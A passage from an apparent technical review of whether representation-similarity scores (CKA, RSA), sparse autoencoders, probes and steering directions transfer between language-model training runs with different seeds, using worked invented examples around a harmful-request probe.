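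Neighbour agreement between pretraining runs of the same recipe can therefore stay about the same as the test becomes finer. This is the most relevant result in the dispute for the researcher with the harmful-request monitor, but it comes from one small model and one set of captions, few of which are likely to involve dangerous requests.

Some of Koepke's other results fit the coarse-versus-fine account less well. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, the rank correlation between vision and language distances reached 51% to 58% of the level between two vision models. Within a single category, where the distinctions are finest, it reached 77% to 85%. So the gap doesn't simply widen as the distinctions become finer. The relative distances between images of different categories must also matter.

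Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. The trend partly held when they measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text, but alignment with vision models levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. The overlap also depends heavily on the layer. When Shi and colleagues took vision features from the last layer instead of the middle one, the median overlap with language models rose from 0.043 to 0.144 for 1,024 images. A small overlap may partly result from comparing the wrong layers.

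### Two theorems about repeated training

Shi and colleagues ask which criteria two independent runs reliably meet. In their experiments, they call agreement reliable if they are 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs fall within a tolerance fixed in advance. They also prove two theorems about models simple enough to solve exactly.

A linear autoencoder compresses an input *x* into a few numbers *Ex* and reconstructs it as *WEx*. Suppose another run learns *VE* in place of *E* and *WV*⁻¹ in place of *W*, where *V* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both runs produce the same outputs. But *V* may stretch some directions, which changes the distances between the compressed inputs. The training data can't determine *V*, because every choice gives the same reconstruction error.

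A version with one number in the middle shows what does determine it. Let *e* be the encoder's weight and *w* the decoder's, so that the output depends only on the product *p* = *ew*. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

*de*/*dt* = −*L*′(*p*) *w* and *dw*/*dt* = −*L*′(*p*) *e*,

where *L* is the loss. It follows that

*d*(*e*² − *w*²)/*dt* = −2*L*′(*p*)(*ew* − *we*) = 0.

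The difference *e*² − *w*² therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. If the best product is 1 and the difference starts at 0, training can end at *e* = *w* = 1. If the difference starts at 3.75, training can end at *e* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, which gives the same output from a representation twice as large. With several numbers in the middle, each direction can stretch by a different amount, so the relative distances depend on the starting weights.

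The theorem shows that more data won't remove this difference. Under gradient flow, two runs from independent random starts almost surely have a CKA below 1, however many examples they see. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes the difference. In the one-number version, it favours *e* = *w* = 1, where *e*² + *w*² = 2, over *e* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, where *e*² + *w*² = 4.25. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights also removes the difference, and very small starting weights nearly do.

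In simulations, none of the 48 pairs of networks trained by plain gradient descent agreed within tolerance on CKA, rescaled distances or neighbour sets at any finite sample size. With weight decay, shared weights or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably on all three measures from 4,096 examples upwards. These results count against the idea that networks naturally share neighbours rather than distances, because both failed to agree under plain gradient descent. In a variant with very small training steps, the typical stretch was strong enough to change 99% of the sets of ten nearest neighbours.

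However, a weaker kind of agreement was reliable at those sample sizes under every training procedure. The columns of activations in the two runs spanned the same subspace, within a small tolerance. This matters for the monitor because a stretch doesn't destroy linearly readable information. If the second run's representation is *Vh* wherever the first run's is *h*, then a probe with weights *w* in the first run has an exact counterpart with weights (*V*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* in the second:

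((*V*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*)·(*Vh*) = *w*·*h*.

The new probe gives every request the same score as the old one. So a CKA below 1 doesn't show that the harmful-request direction is missing, although the old probe may need refitting.

The second theorem concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones further apart. It compares two common objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a small model with a finite set of possible inputs. As both samples grow, the two learners come to agree on the order of all distances, and hence on neighbours and spanning trees. Their actual distances remain different. If InfoNCE gives a squared distance *D*, the spectral loss gives

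2(1 − exp(−*D*/(2*t*))),

where *t* is a parameter of the model. With *t* = 0.5, for instance, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order survives, but the second is now only 1.37 times the first. Two runs with the *same* objective come to agree on distances as well.

Simulations confirmed this, but exact agreement took a great deal of data. With up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million) examples, no pair of learners agreed on the order of all 28 distances between eight test inputs. With 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), 94 of 96 pairs agreed.

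### Where trained networks contradicted the predictions

Shi and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, which has about five million images in the style of CIFAR-10. To test the first theorem, they added a final stage of two matrices, which can cancel each other's stretches as the encoder and decoder do. They also used different samples of training images across runs, so the runs differed in more than the seed.

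The prediction for training with weight decay held. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed within tolerance on both rescaled distances and neighbours. The researchers had predicted that neither kind of agreement would be reliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours.

That result is weak because the tolerance, which came from differences between pilot runs, allowed as many as 84% of neighbours to differ. On average, the outputs of two runs shared only about 19% of their ten nearest neighbours. Agreement between runs can therefore be reliable but too loose to support a claim about a particular concept.

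Without weight decay, 65 of 96 pairs agreed on rescaled distances in the first experiment, but only 5 of 96 did in a second experiment that set tolerances separately for each training procedure and sample size. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this comparison, because a slightly looser tolerance could change the result. The first experiment also contradicted another prediction, that small starting weights would make agreement on distances reliable.

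The second experiment helps explain why the theorem transferred poorly. These networks trained with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Momentum created new imbalances between the two matrices, and by the end of training these were almost unrelated to the starting ones. When the researchers trained the final stage by gradient flow instead, the starting imbalance persisted and made runs differ more, but this effect was only about a fifth as large as momentum's. Under momentum with 250,000 images, about 71% of the extra disagreement came from a stretch common to all the runs, which magnified other differences between them.

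The contrastive theorem matched the results less well. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with the two objectives differed in their neighbours as well as their distances. According to the theorem, a single order-preserving stretch should account for all of the difference that remains after adjusting for scale and a constant shift. In these networks, it typically accounted for 15%.

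## How two layers can match when one feature is missing

An invented example shows how little a whole-layer score can change when one feature is missing.

A researcher feeds 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to two new runs, A and B. Their layers are identical, except that run A shifts every harmful prompt by the same amount along one direction that run B lacks. A probe along that direction separates the two classes perfectly in run A, while a probe in run B does no better than chance on new prompts.

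The 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs, 2,500 of which contain one harmful and one harmless prompt. In run B, the squared distances between paired prompts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In run A, the extra direction adds 0.1 to the squared distance for each harmful–harmless pair and nothing for the others.

Let *S* be a pair's squared distance in run B, and let *H* be 1 for harmful–harmless pairs and 0 for the rest. Run A's RDM then contains *S* + 0.1*H* where run B's contains *S*. About half the pairs have *H* = 1, so the variance of 0.1*H* is 0.1² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. The variance of *S* is 0.04. If *S* and *H* are uncorrelated, this is also the covariance of the two RDMs, and their correlation is

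0.04 / (0.2 × √(0.04 + 0.0025)) = 0.2 / √0.0425 = 0.97.

The missing feature accounts for about 5% of the layer's total variance. Total variance is half the mean squared distance between inputs, which comes to about 0.5 for the shared structure and 0.025 for the feature. The shared structure could consist of 50 directions with a variance of 0.01 each, since these would give the assumed mean and spread. The feature would then vary more than any other direction in run A, and the correlation would still be 0.97. To lower it to 0.66, the level Mehrer's team measured between ordinary reruns of one classifier, the feature would have to add about 0.45 to each harmful–harmless pair.

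The calculation assumes that the extra direction is at right angles to the shared ones, because squared distances add up only in that case. It also assumes that harm is unrelated to everything else about the prompts. If harmful prompts tended to concern different topics from harmless ones, so that *S* and *H* had a correlation of 0.3, the RDM correlation would rise slightly, to 0.98. A probe on run B could then beat chance by detecting the topic.

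### Thresholding the same two tables

One might expect topological RSA to do better. In its most extreme form, both thresholds equal the median, so the table shows only whether each pair is near or far. If *S* is normally distributed, the median is 1 in run B and 1.05 in run A.

A harmful–harmless pair changes from near to far in run A if *S* is between 0.95 and 1. Any other pair changes from far to near if *S* is between 1 and 1.05. Each interval is a quarter of a standard deviation wide and contains 9.9% of a normal distribution, so 9.9% of all pairs change label. Half the entries in each table are "near", so the correlation between the tables is 1 − 2 × 0.099 = 0.80.

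This looks like a clearer warning than 0.97, but noise causes nearly the same drop. Suppose run A has no extra feature, and its distances differ from run B's only by normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.0025. The ordinary correlation is again 0.97, and after thresholding it is

(2/π) arcsin(0.970) = 0.84.

A researcher who sees 0.80 can't tell whether a feature is missing or the runs are just slightly noisier than expected. Noise affects all pairs alike, while the missing feature always makes harmful–harmless pairs look further apart in run A. The researcher would have to sort the pairs by harm to see this pattern, because neither score separates them that way.

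### The same problem in trained networks

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that comes close to this invented case. The network learned to report two independent features of its input, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It reported both correctly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

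RSA gave high similarity scores between this network and networks trained only on the easy feature, even though those networks couldn't compute the hard feature. It also gave networks trained only on hard features lower similarity scores with each other than with networks trained on easy features from the same inputs.

This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also be computed in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, so two runs may give the same answers but represent the inputs differently. Whether a request is harmful seems likely to be a hard feature, because it depends on combinations of words ("kill" with "person" but not with "process").

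CKA can also fail to detect missing components. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. A distance based on Procrustes rotation changed detectably when about 85% were gone and the probe's accuracy was still 70%.

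In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers to make their similarity scores against recordings from monkeys' brains as high as possible. The monkeys had been judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots. For one set of recordings, even when CKA was close to its maximum of 1, a decoder identified which of the two tasks the monkey was doing less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings.

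CKA can stay high when a feature is missing because it gives extra weight to high-variance directions. Suppose a layer has two components with variances 9 and 1, and noise replaces the smaller one. The formulas of Cloos and colleagues then give a CKA of 81/82, or 0.99. Normalized Bures similarity, a related score that uses the variances without squaring them, falls to 0.90.

### A shared feature in layers that don't match

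The reverse can also happen. Let a third run, G, have the harmful-request feature at the same strength as run A, but let the rest of its structure be unrelated to A's. The RDMs now share only the 0.1*H* term, so their correlation is

0.0025 / 0.0425 = 0.06.

A probe can read harm perfectly in both runs of the pair that shares the feature, yet that pair scores 0.06, while the pair that doesn't share it scores 0.97.

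Two layers with exactly the same information can have very different RDMs. In the four-request example, one unit tracked the verb and the other tracked harm. Suppose a rerun has 16 copies of the verb unit but still one harm unit. The distance between "kill" and "steal" requests grows from 5 to 20, the distance between harmful and harmless ones stays at 12, and the correlation between the old and new RDMs is −0.12. The rule "flag the request if the harm unit exceeds 6" still works as well as before. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that duplicating units like this can make the RDMs of functionally equivalent networks arbitrarily different.

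Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive a similar result for layers that hold more features than they have units. Each layer in their model computes *y* = *Az*, where *z* lists the strengths of *n* features and *A* squeezes them into *m* units. Two runs have the same features but independent random matrices *A*. For Gaussian matrices, the expected RSA score is roughly

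*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

With 1,000 features in 100 units, that is about 0.09. No information has to be lost, because a decoder can recover all the features if only a few are active at a time. In their simulations, some pairs of runs that shared only part of their features outscored pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them were more compressed.

Assuming independent matrices is pessimistic for two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds, since they may well pack their features in similar ways. But when Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of compressors from different seeds on identical features, agreement between the raw activations still fell as compression increased. The recovered features agreed almost perfectly until there were too few units to recover them.

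### Different features with the same distances

The choice of inputs can also make two layers match when one lacks a feature. If harmful prompts in a test set always contain alarming words and harmless ones never do, a run that detects harmful intent and a run that detects alarming words may produce identical RDMs.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks that behave like this. They trained one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained on the copies relied completely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

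In one version, the researchers chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the network trained with these pixels and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Without the pixel, the score was low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the test images a "modulation effect".

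In another experiment, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy, with animate things near each other and faces nearer still. The resulting networks matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained network did. Many properties of natural images follow the same hierarchy, so accidental mimicry seems plausible even when nobody has positioned a pixel. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show that such mimicry explains any published match.

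Statistical correction helps only when the confound has been measured. Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each similarity matrix that the raw images predict. They also tested whether this made it easier to recognise related networks, in this case pairs of classifiers trained on two different image collections, by checking whether they scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they recognised every related pair with corrected CKA, but 0% or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last four blocks, they recognised no more than 4% with either measure. The same method could remove the effect of shared wording from a comparison of prompts.

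### How RSA's defenders reply

Schütt describes the RDM as a generalisation of decoding. A probe reads one projection of the activations, while the full table of distances determines what *any* linear probe could read, provided the noise is equal in all directions. This is correct, and it holds in the invented example. Subtracting run B's RDM from run A's leaves exactly 0.1 for every harmful–harmless pair and 0 for all other pairs, so the missing feature is visible in the two tables. It disappears only when the researcher reduces them to a single correlation.

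Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA is the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, taken over random targets that a probe might predict. "Harmful or harmless" is only one of very many such targets. The paper also gives formulas for the targets on which two layers agree most and least, and suggests fixing the target in advance when a researcher has a specific hypothesis.

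In RSA's version of this, the researcher writes down the RDM that a hypothesis predicts and correlates it with each run's RDM. In the invented example, the predicted RDM has 1 for harmful–harmless pairs and 0 for all others, and it correlates at 0.24 with run A's RDM and 0 with run B's. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this use of RSA and say they object only to inferring a shared mechanism from a match between two complex systems.

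Philosophers who are holists would reject that objection. They hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the score still changes with the test images. The dispute hardly matters for a safety monitor, because on either view a run that responds to alarming words will miss a politely worded dangerous request.

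Yamins and Nayebi offer a more ambitious defence. They split a layer's similarity table into a core that the task requires and a remainder due to redundancy, such as duplicated units, and argue that researchers should compare the cores. They also prove that if two networks match up to a linear map in two neighbouring layers, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units in the first layer have an exact counterpart, where *d* is the number of units in that layer and *m* is the smallest number of nonlinear units that a network of that design needs to solve the task.

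This is a reason to expect features to recur when a task needs them. It doesn't apply to runs A and B, which fail the theorem's first condition because no linear map can recover the extra direction from run B. It is also unclear whether predicting text requires a direction for harmful requests. In transformers, the result about matching units holds inside the attention and feedforward parts but not in the residual stream, where researchers often look for such directions.

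### Prompt pairs that differ only in harm

A better choice of inputs can make the comparison far more sensitive. The two prompts in each of the earlier 50 pairs, one harmful and one harmless, are similarly worded and share almost everything except harm. Their squared distance might therefore be 0.02 in run B, instead of 1, and 0.12 in run A.

The researcher can ignore the other 99% of the table and subtract the harmless activation vector from the harmful one in each pair. If the remaining differences in wording are random, averaging the results over the pairs shrinks their effect but preserves the feature, because it points the same way in every pair.

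| Invented example | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance, unmatched harmful and harmless prompts | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared distance within matched pairs | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Squared length of the average difference, unmatched prompts | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Squared length of the average difference, matched pairs | 0.1004 | 0.0004 |

The wording contributes 0.02/50 = 0.0004 to the last row, so run A's figure is about 250 times run B's. The directions of the differences also distinguish the runs. The differences for two separate pairs have an average cosine of 0.1/0.12 = 0.83 in run A and about 0 in run B. These comparisons don't require aligning the two runs first, because rotation doesn't change lengths or cosines.

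*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) describes a method the researcher could use to check whether two runs rank prompts by harmfulness in the same way. The method finds the axis that best separates the classes in each network, projects every input onto it, and correlates the two networks' projections within each class. This ignores everything that doesn't bear on the decision, but it works only if the feature represents degrees of harm. If the feature takes one value for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, as in run A, only noise is left to correlate within each class.

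Matched pairs don't remove confounds that all the pairs share. If every harmful version mentions a person and every harmless one mentions software, a direction for "mentions a person" passes the test too. The detectors Tsatsos tested flagged many harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, so alarming wording is an obvious confound to rule out. Researchers can do this by varying harm and wording separately, with harmless prompts that sound alarming ("how to kill a Python process") and harmful ones that sound bland ("how to read a neighbour's email"). Averaging the effect of harm over both kinds of wording cancels the effect of wording, as long as the two effects are additive.

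Harm is harder to separate from the model's tendency to refuse. A direction that tracks whether the model will refuse a request would match the harm labels on nearly every prompt. Telling the two apart requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

A run can also give a negative result while still representing harm. It might represent harm along one direction for weapons, another for fraud and a third for hacking. The differences would then partly cancel in the average, even though a nonlinear probe, or a separate linear probe for each topic, could detect harm without difficulty. The distances within pairs would still be large, so a run with large distances but a short average difference has probably not lost the concept.

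## Small language models retrained from different seeds

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a tool built on one run will work on another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this directly with SAEs and steering directions, which are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The main models studied were nine runs of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The runs came from the seed suite that van der Wal and colleagues released. Each run in the suite trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The suite includes 154 checkpoints per run, so researchers can follow how a mechanism develops as well as compare the finished models.

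McCann also trained a toy transformer with two layers and 64 dimensions. It takes strings of brackets as input and outputs each bracket's type, its nesting depth, and whether the string is still valid.

### An SAE that fails on the next seed

McCann trained an SAE on one run and applied it to the activations of other runs for the same text. The score was explained variance,

EV = 1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

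where *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector *h*, and *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. McCann then rotated the second run's activations to line up with the first run's and applied the same SAE again. The ranges cover different points in the network.

| Runs | EV before rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
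| Toy, shared input and output weights | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70M | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

For the toy runs in the first row, McCann copied one run's trained input and output weights into the others and froze them. In these runs, a rotation brings the SAE within 0.025 of its score on its own run, which is the paper's headline result. Until McCann applied the rotation in Pythia-70M, the SAE scored below zero from the third layer's output onwards.

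### Fitting the rotation

The rotation comes from a Procrustes fit, which runs A and C from the first section can illustrate. Run C is run A turned by about 53°, but suppose a researcher has only the two lists of points. The first step is to subtract each run's average point:

| Request | Run A, centred | Run C, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a person | (−2.5, 6) | (−6.3, 1.6) |
| Steal a car | (2.5, 6) | (−3.3, 5.6) |
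| Kill a process | (−2.5, −6) | (3.3, −5.6) |
| Steal the show | (2.5, −6) | (6.3, −1.6) |

Next, the researcher looks for the angle θ that brings run C's points as close as possible to run A's. If *a* and *c* are a request's centred points in the two runs, the total squared distance after the turn is

Σ‖*a*‖² + Σ‖*c*‖² − 2(*P* cos θ + *Q* sin θ),

where *P* = Σ(*c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂) and *Q* = Σ(*c*₁*a*₂ − *c*₂*a*₁). The table gives *P* = 101.4 and *Q* = −135.2. The distance is smallest when tan θ = *Q*/*P* = −1.33, which means turning run C clockwise by 53°. The remaining distance is 169 + 169 − 2 × 169 = 0, so the fit is perfect.

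The researcher can now transfer a detector from run A to run C. Run A's harm direction, (0, 1), becomes (−0.8, 0.6) in run C, where the four requests again score 12, 12, 0 and 0.

A full fit also allows reflections, since run B is a mirror image of run A. With more dimensions, the singular value decomposition from the first section finds the best rotation or reflection in one calculation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method needs paired inputs and layers of equal width. It also cites earlier work in which a Procrustes fit aligned the later layers of image networks from different seeds as accurately as a general linear map.

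### Rotations that look random

The rotations between Pythia-70M runs looked completely random. McCann measured how far each rotation *R* was from no rotation at all, which depends only on its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries):

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*).

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, and tr(*R*)/*d* is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. A random rotation has an average cosine near zero, so the expected distance is √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The measured average distance was 31.99.

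The eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations. Neither check rules out a mere reordering of the units, because shifting each unit's number by one gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. But McCann also measured the distance from each rotation to the closest reordering, and it was still 29.6.

A direction copied unchanged between these runs is therefore little better than a random one. Directions also turned within a single run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run, the distance was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44°. An SAE trained at the earlier step had an EV of −0.86 at the later step, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation.

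### What the restored score measures

A high EV after rotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the toy network's SAE can reconstruct almost any data with the right mean and covariance, whether or not the data contain the network's features. When McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the EV was between 0.94 and 0.98. Rotated activations from other runs scored only slightly higher.

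Checking whether each SAE feature responds to the same text in both runs is more informative. McCann put both runs' activations through one SAE and correlated each feature's strength across tokens. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of the features in each layer had a correlation above 0.5.

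McCann concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. This seems too strong for individual features, since even a correlation of 0.44 means only 19% of the variance is shared.

The toy runs also differed in how much they relied on each component. McCann aligned the runs' weights as closely as possible and replaced each of ten components with its average output. The resulting losses correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs, although most of the runs gave nearly identical answers.

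*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives better evidence that a rotation can line up particular inputs. It compares models trained separately on different languages, and tests whether the activation nearest to an input from one language belongs to its counterpart in the other. The nearest activation was the correct one 0.2% of the time before a Procrustes rotation and 88.7% of the time after. Noise with the right covariance would fail this test. More flexible maps had smaller errors than the rotation but retrieved fewer correct matches, possibly because they distorted the angles between inputs.

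### Dictionaries that match too well

One of McCann's results seems incompatible with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and matched each direction in one run's dictionary to the closest direction in another's, without rotating either dictionary. In the middle layers of Pythia-70M, at least 99% of directions had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

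If one run's activations are a rotated copy of another's, the dictionary should rotate too. Suppose that run A's activations are *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary, and that run B's are *Qh*, where *Q* is a random rotation. Then *Qh* ≈ (*QD*)*z*, so run B's natural dictionary is *QD*, whose directions are unrelated to those in *D*. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

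McCann's explanation is that the decoders (the dictionaries) agree across runs, while the encoders, which read the activations, work in rotated frames. This explains why an SAE fails on another run's activations but not why the dictionaries agree. The decoder has to rebuild activations in the same space the encoder reads from, so it can't keep the same directions when that space rotates.

The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary and moved little during training. McCann does not say whether they shared starting weights, but an SAE can stay close to where it started. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the directions of an SAE trained on activations from Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.895 with its random starting directions.

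If two SAEs start with the same direction and change it in unrelated ways, so that each final direction has a cosine of *c* to the original, the two final directions would have a cosine of *c*² to each other. McCann's average of about 0.92 requires a *c* of 0.96, which isn't much higher than 0.895.

The chance level of 0.16 rules out a near-perfect match by chance here, although *Feature Lottery?* also suggests that two large random dictionaries can be matched that way. Real agreement between the dictionaries would be surprising too, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations shared only 42% of their features in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

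Either of two tests could settle whether the directions track features or are left over from a shared start, but McCann reports neither. A researcher could give the SAEs different starting weights, or rotate one dictionary before matching it. Rotation should preserve or improve the match if the directions track features, and destroy it if they are left over from the shared start.

Even a real match between directions wouldn't show that two features are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two features can have identical dictionary directions but uncorrelated activity, and the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Correlations between features' responses are therefore better evidence of a match than cosines between their directions.

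### Mixed results for steering

McCann computed each steering direction as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. In the toy runs with shared input and output weights, one direction raised the reported nesting depth about as much in other runs as in its own. Another, which stopped the network from reporting invalid strings, needed about four times the strength to work in other runs. A third had no effect in its own run at low strength but reduced other runs' accuracy by 18 percentage points.

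Transfer was worse between Pythia-70M runs, which share no weights. McCann tested directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Each changed other runs' next-word predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the original run's.

McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and at one point describes the sign as reversed. But the measurements used KL divergence, which can't show a reversal because it is never negative and measures only how much the predictions changed. The sentiment direction might have made another run's output more negative in tone, or just less coherent. A random direction might have had the same effect, but McCann doesn't report testing one.

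McCann also claims that a Procrustes fit transfers steering directions, but every steering result in the paper comes from an unrotated direction. The best evidence for steering with rotated directions comes from pairs of different models. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering directions translated by Procrustes rotations scored 5.6 points lower, on average, than directions computed in the target model. A researcher could test this convincingly across seeds by fitting the rotation on some concepts and steering with others, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does between different models.

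A probe can transfer well between runs even when a steering direction doesn't. If run B's activations are *Vh* wherever run A's are *h*, a steering direction *s* becomes *Vs*, while a probe *w* becomes (*V*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, as with the linear autoencoders. These two mappings are the same when *V* is a rotation, but not when it stretches the space. For example, if *V* doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) for steering and (0.5, 2) for probing, which are 62° apart.

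*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that probes transferred between different language models better and more evenly than steering did. Probes transferred with the second rule kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, and a Procrustes rotation did about as well in 10 of 12 pairs. The paper didn't test steering with the Procrustes rotation.

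### The same ability in a different layer

A mechanism can also move to another layer when the seed changes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested how well the distance between the word's activation vectors in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also measured how strongly each attention head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

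In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 became attentive as the ability emerged. Disabling them hurt performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott then repeated the measurements on nine seeds, but did not repeat the disabling. The ability developed at similar points in training in all nine, and attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest.

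Rivière and Trott say these runs used identical batches of text, which would mean the starting weights caused the difference. But van der Wal and colleagues say the seed also changed the batches, so either could be the cause.

The mechanism is also fairly crude. In phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended to "of" instead of "friendly". That head may be one of the previous-token heads that Trott found in layers 3 and 4 of the same model, in which case the two results are partly the same finding. Pythia-14M was also poor at the task, explaining 15% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 52% for Pythia-410M.

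Still, a shift of one layer is enough to make a layer-by-layer comparison misleading. Suppose run A separates the two meanings of "lamb" in layer 3, run B does so in layer 4, and the runs are otherwise alike. The table shows which layers of each run have this distinction.

| Where the researcher looks | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output of layer 3 | Present | Absent |
| Residual stream after layer 3 | Present | Absent |
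| Attention output of layer 4 | Absent | Present |
| Residual stream after layer 4 | Present | Present |

The runs share the mechanism, but their attention outputs at the same depth differ in both layers. In the residual stream, the mismatch disappears after layer 4 because each layer adds its output to those of earlier layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 3 would wrongly conclude that run B lacked the distinction.

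Pairing each layer with its most similar layer in the other run may not help. In the previous section's invented example, a missing feature lowered the correlation between RDMs only to 0.97, so run A's layer 3 could still pair with run B's layer 3 and pass the layer-identification test. It is safer to search every layer for the mechanism based on what it does, and to calibrate for the size of the search.

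In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable attention heads are across training runs of language models similar to GPT-2. They trained most designs 50 times and scored each head by how closely its attention pattern matched that of the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

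When heads could be matched across any layers, middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. But the scores rose only slightly, so movement between layers explains only a small part of the instability. The early layers' high scores may also be partly due to redundancy, because heads there resemble one another, which makes a good match easier to find.

Bali and colleagues found that training with a form of weight decay made attention heads in the deeper models more repeatable across seeds, with almost no effect on performance. They also found that the residual stream, as measured by CKA, was more stable than the heads that write to it, although CKA and the head scores aren't on the same scale.

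### Which mechanisms to expect in another run

Trott treats each trained network as a sample from a population of possible networks, so a claim about one circuit has to specify which other networks it covers and in what respect they should agree. Two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same. A shared position or time of development strengthens the case but isn't required. By this standard, the heads in layers 3 and 4 could be the same mechanism if disabling the layer-4 heads had the same effect as disabling the layer-3 heads.

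Previous-token attention also developed at similar times across model sizes. Its course over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, with larger models developing it slightly earlier. Trott expects mechanisms to recur when they work directly on tokens and clearly help to predict the next one. This describes previous-token heads well, but a direction for harmful requests less so, because harm is a human category that helps with prediction only indirectly.

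Van der Wal and colleagues provide some evidence that more abstract information also recurs across seeds. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and the probes' performance developed similarly across seeds. But they fitted new probes to each run, so their results don't show that a direction found in one run would work in another. They also identified two Pythia-410M runs with unstable training and unusually low accuracy. A researcher who used one of these runs could mistake its faults for ordinary variation between seeds.

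A more serious limit is that Fehlauer and colleagues found lasting differences in next-word predictions between runs of the smallest Pythia models. If two networks differed only by an exact rotation throughout, with matching changes to their weights, their predictions would be identical, so these runs must differ in other ways too. They therefore don't fit McCann's description of independently trained transformers as computing the same function.

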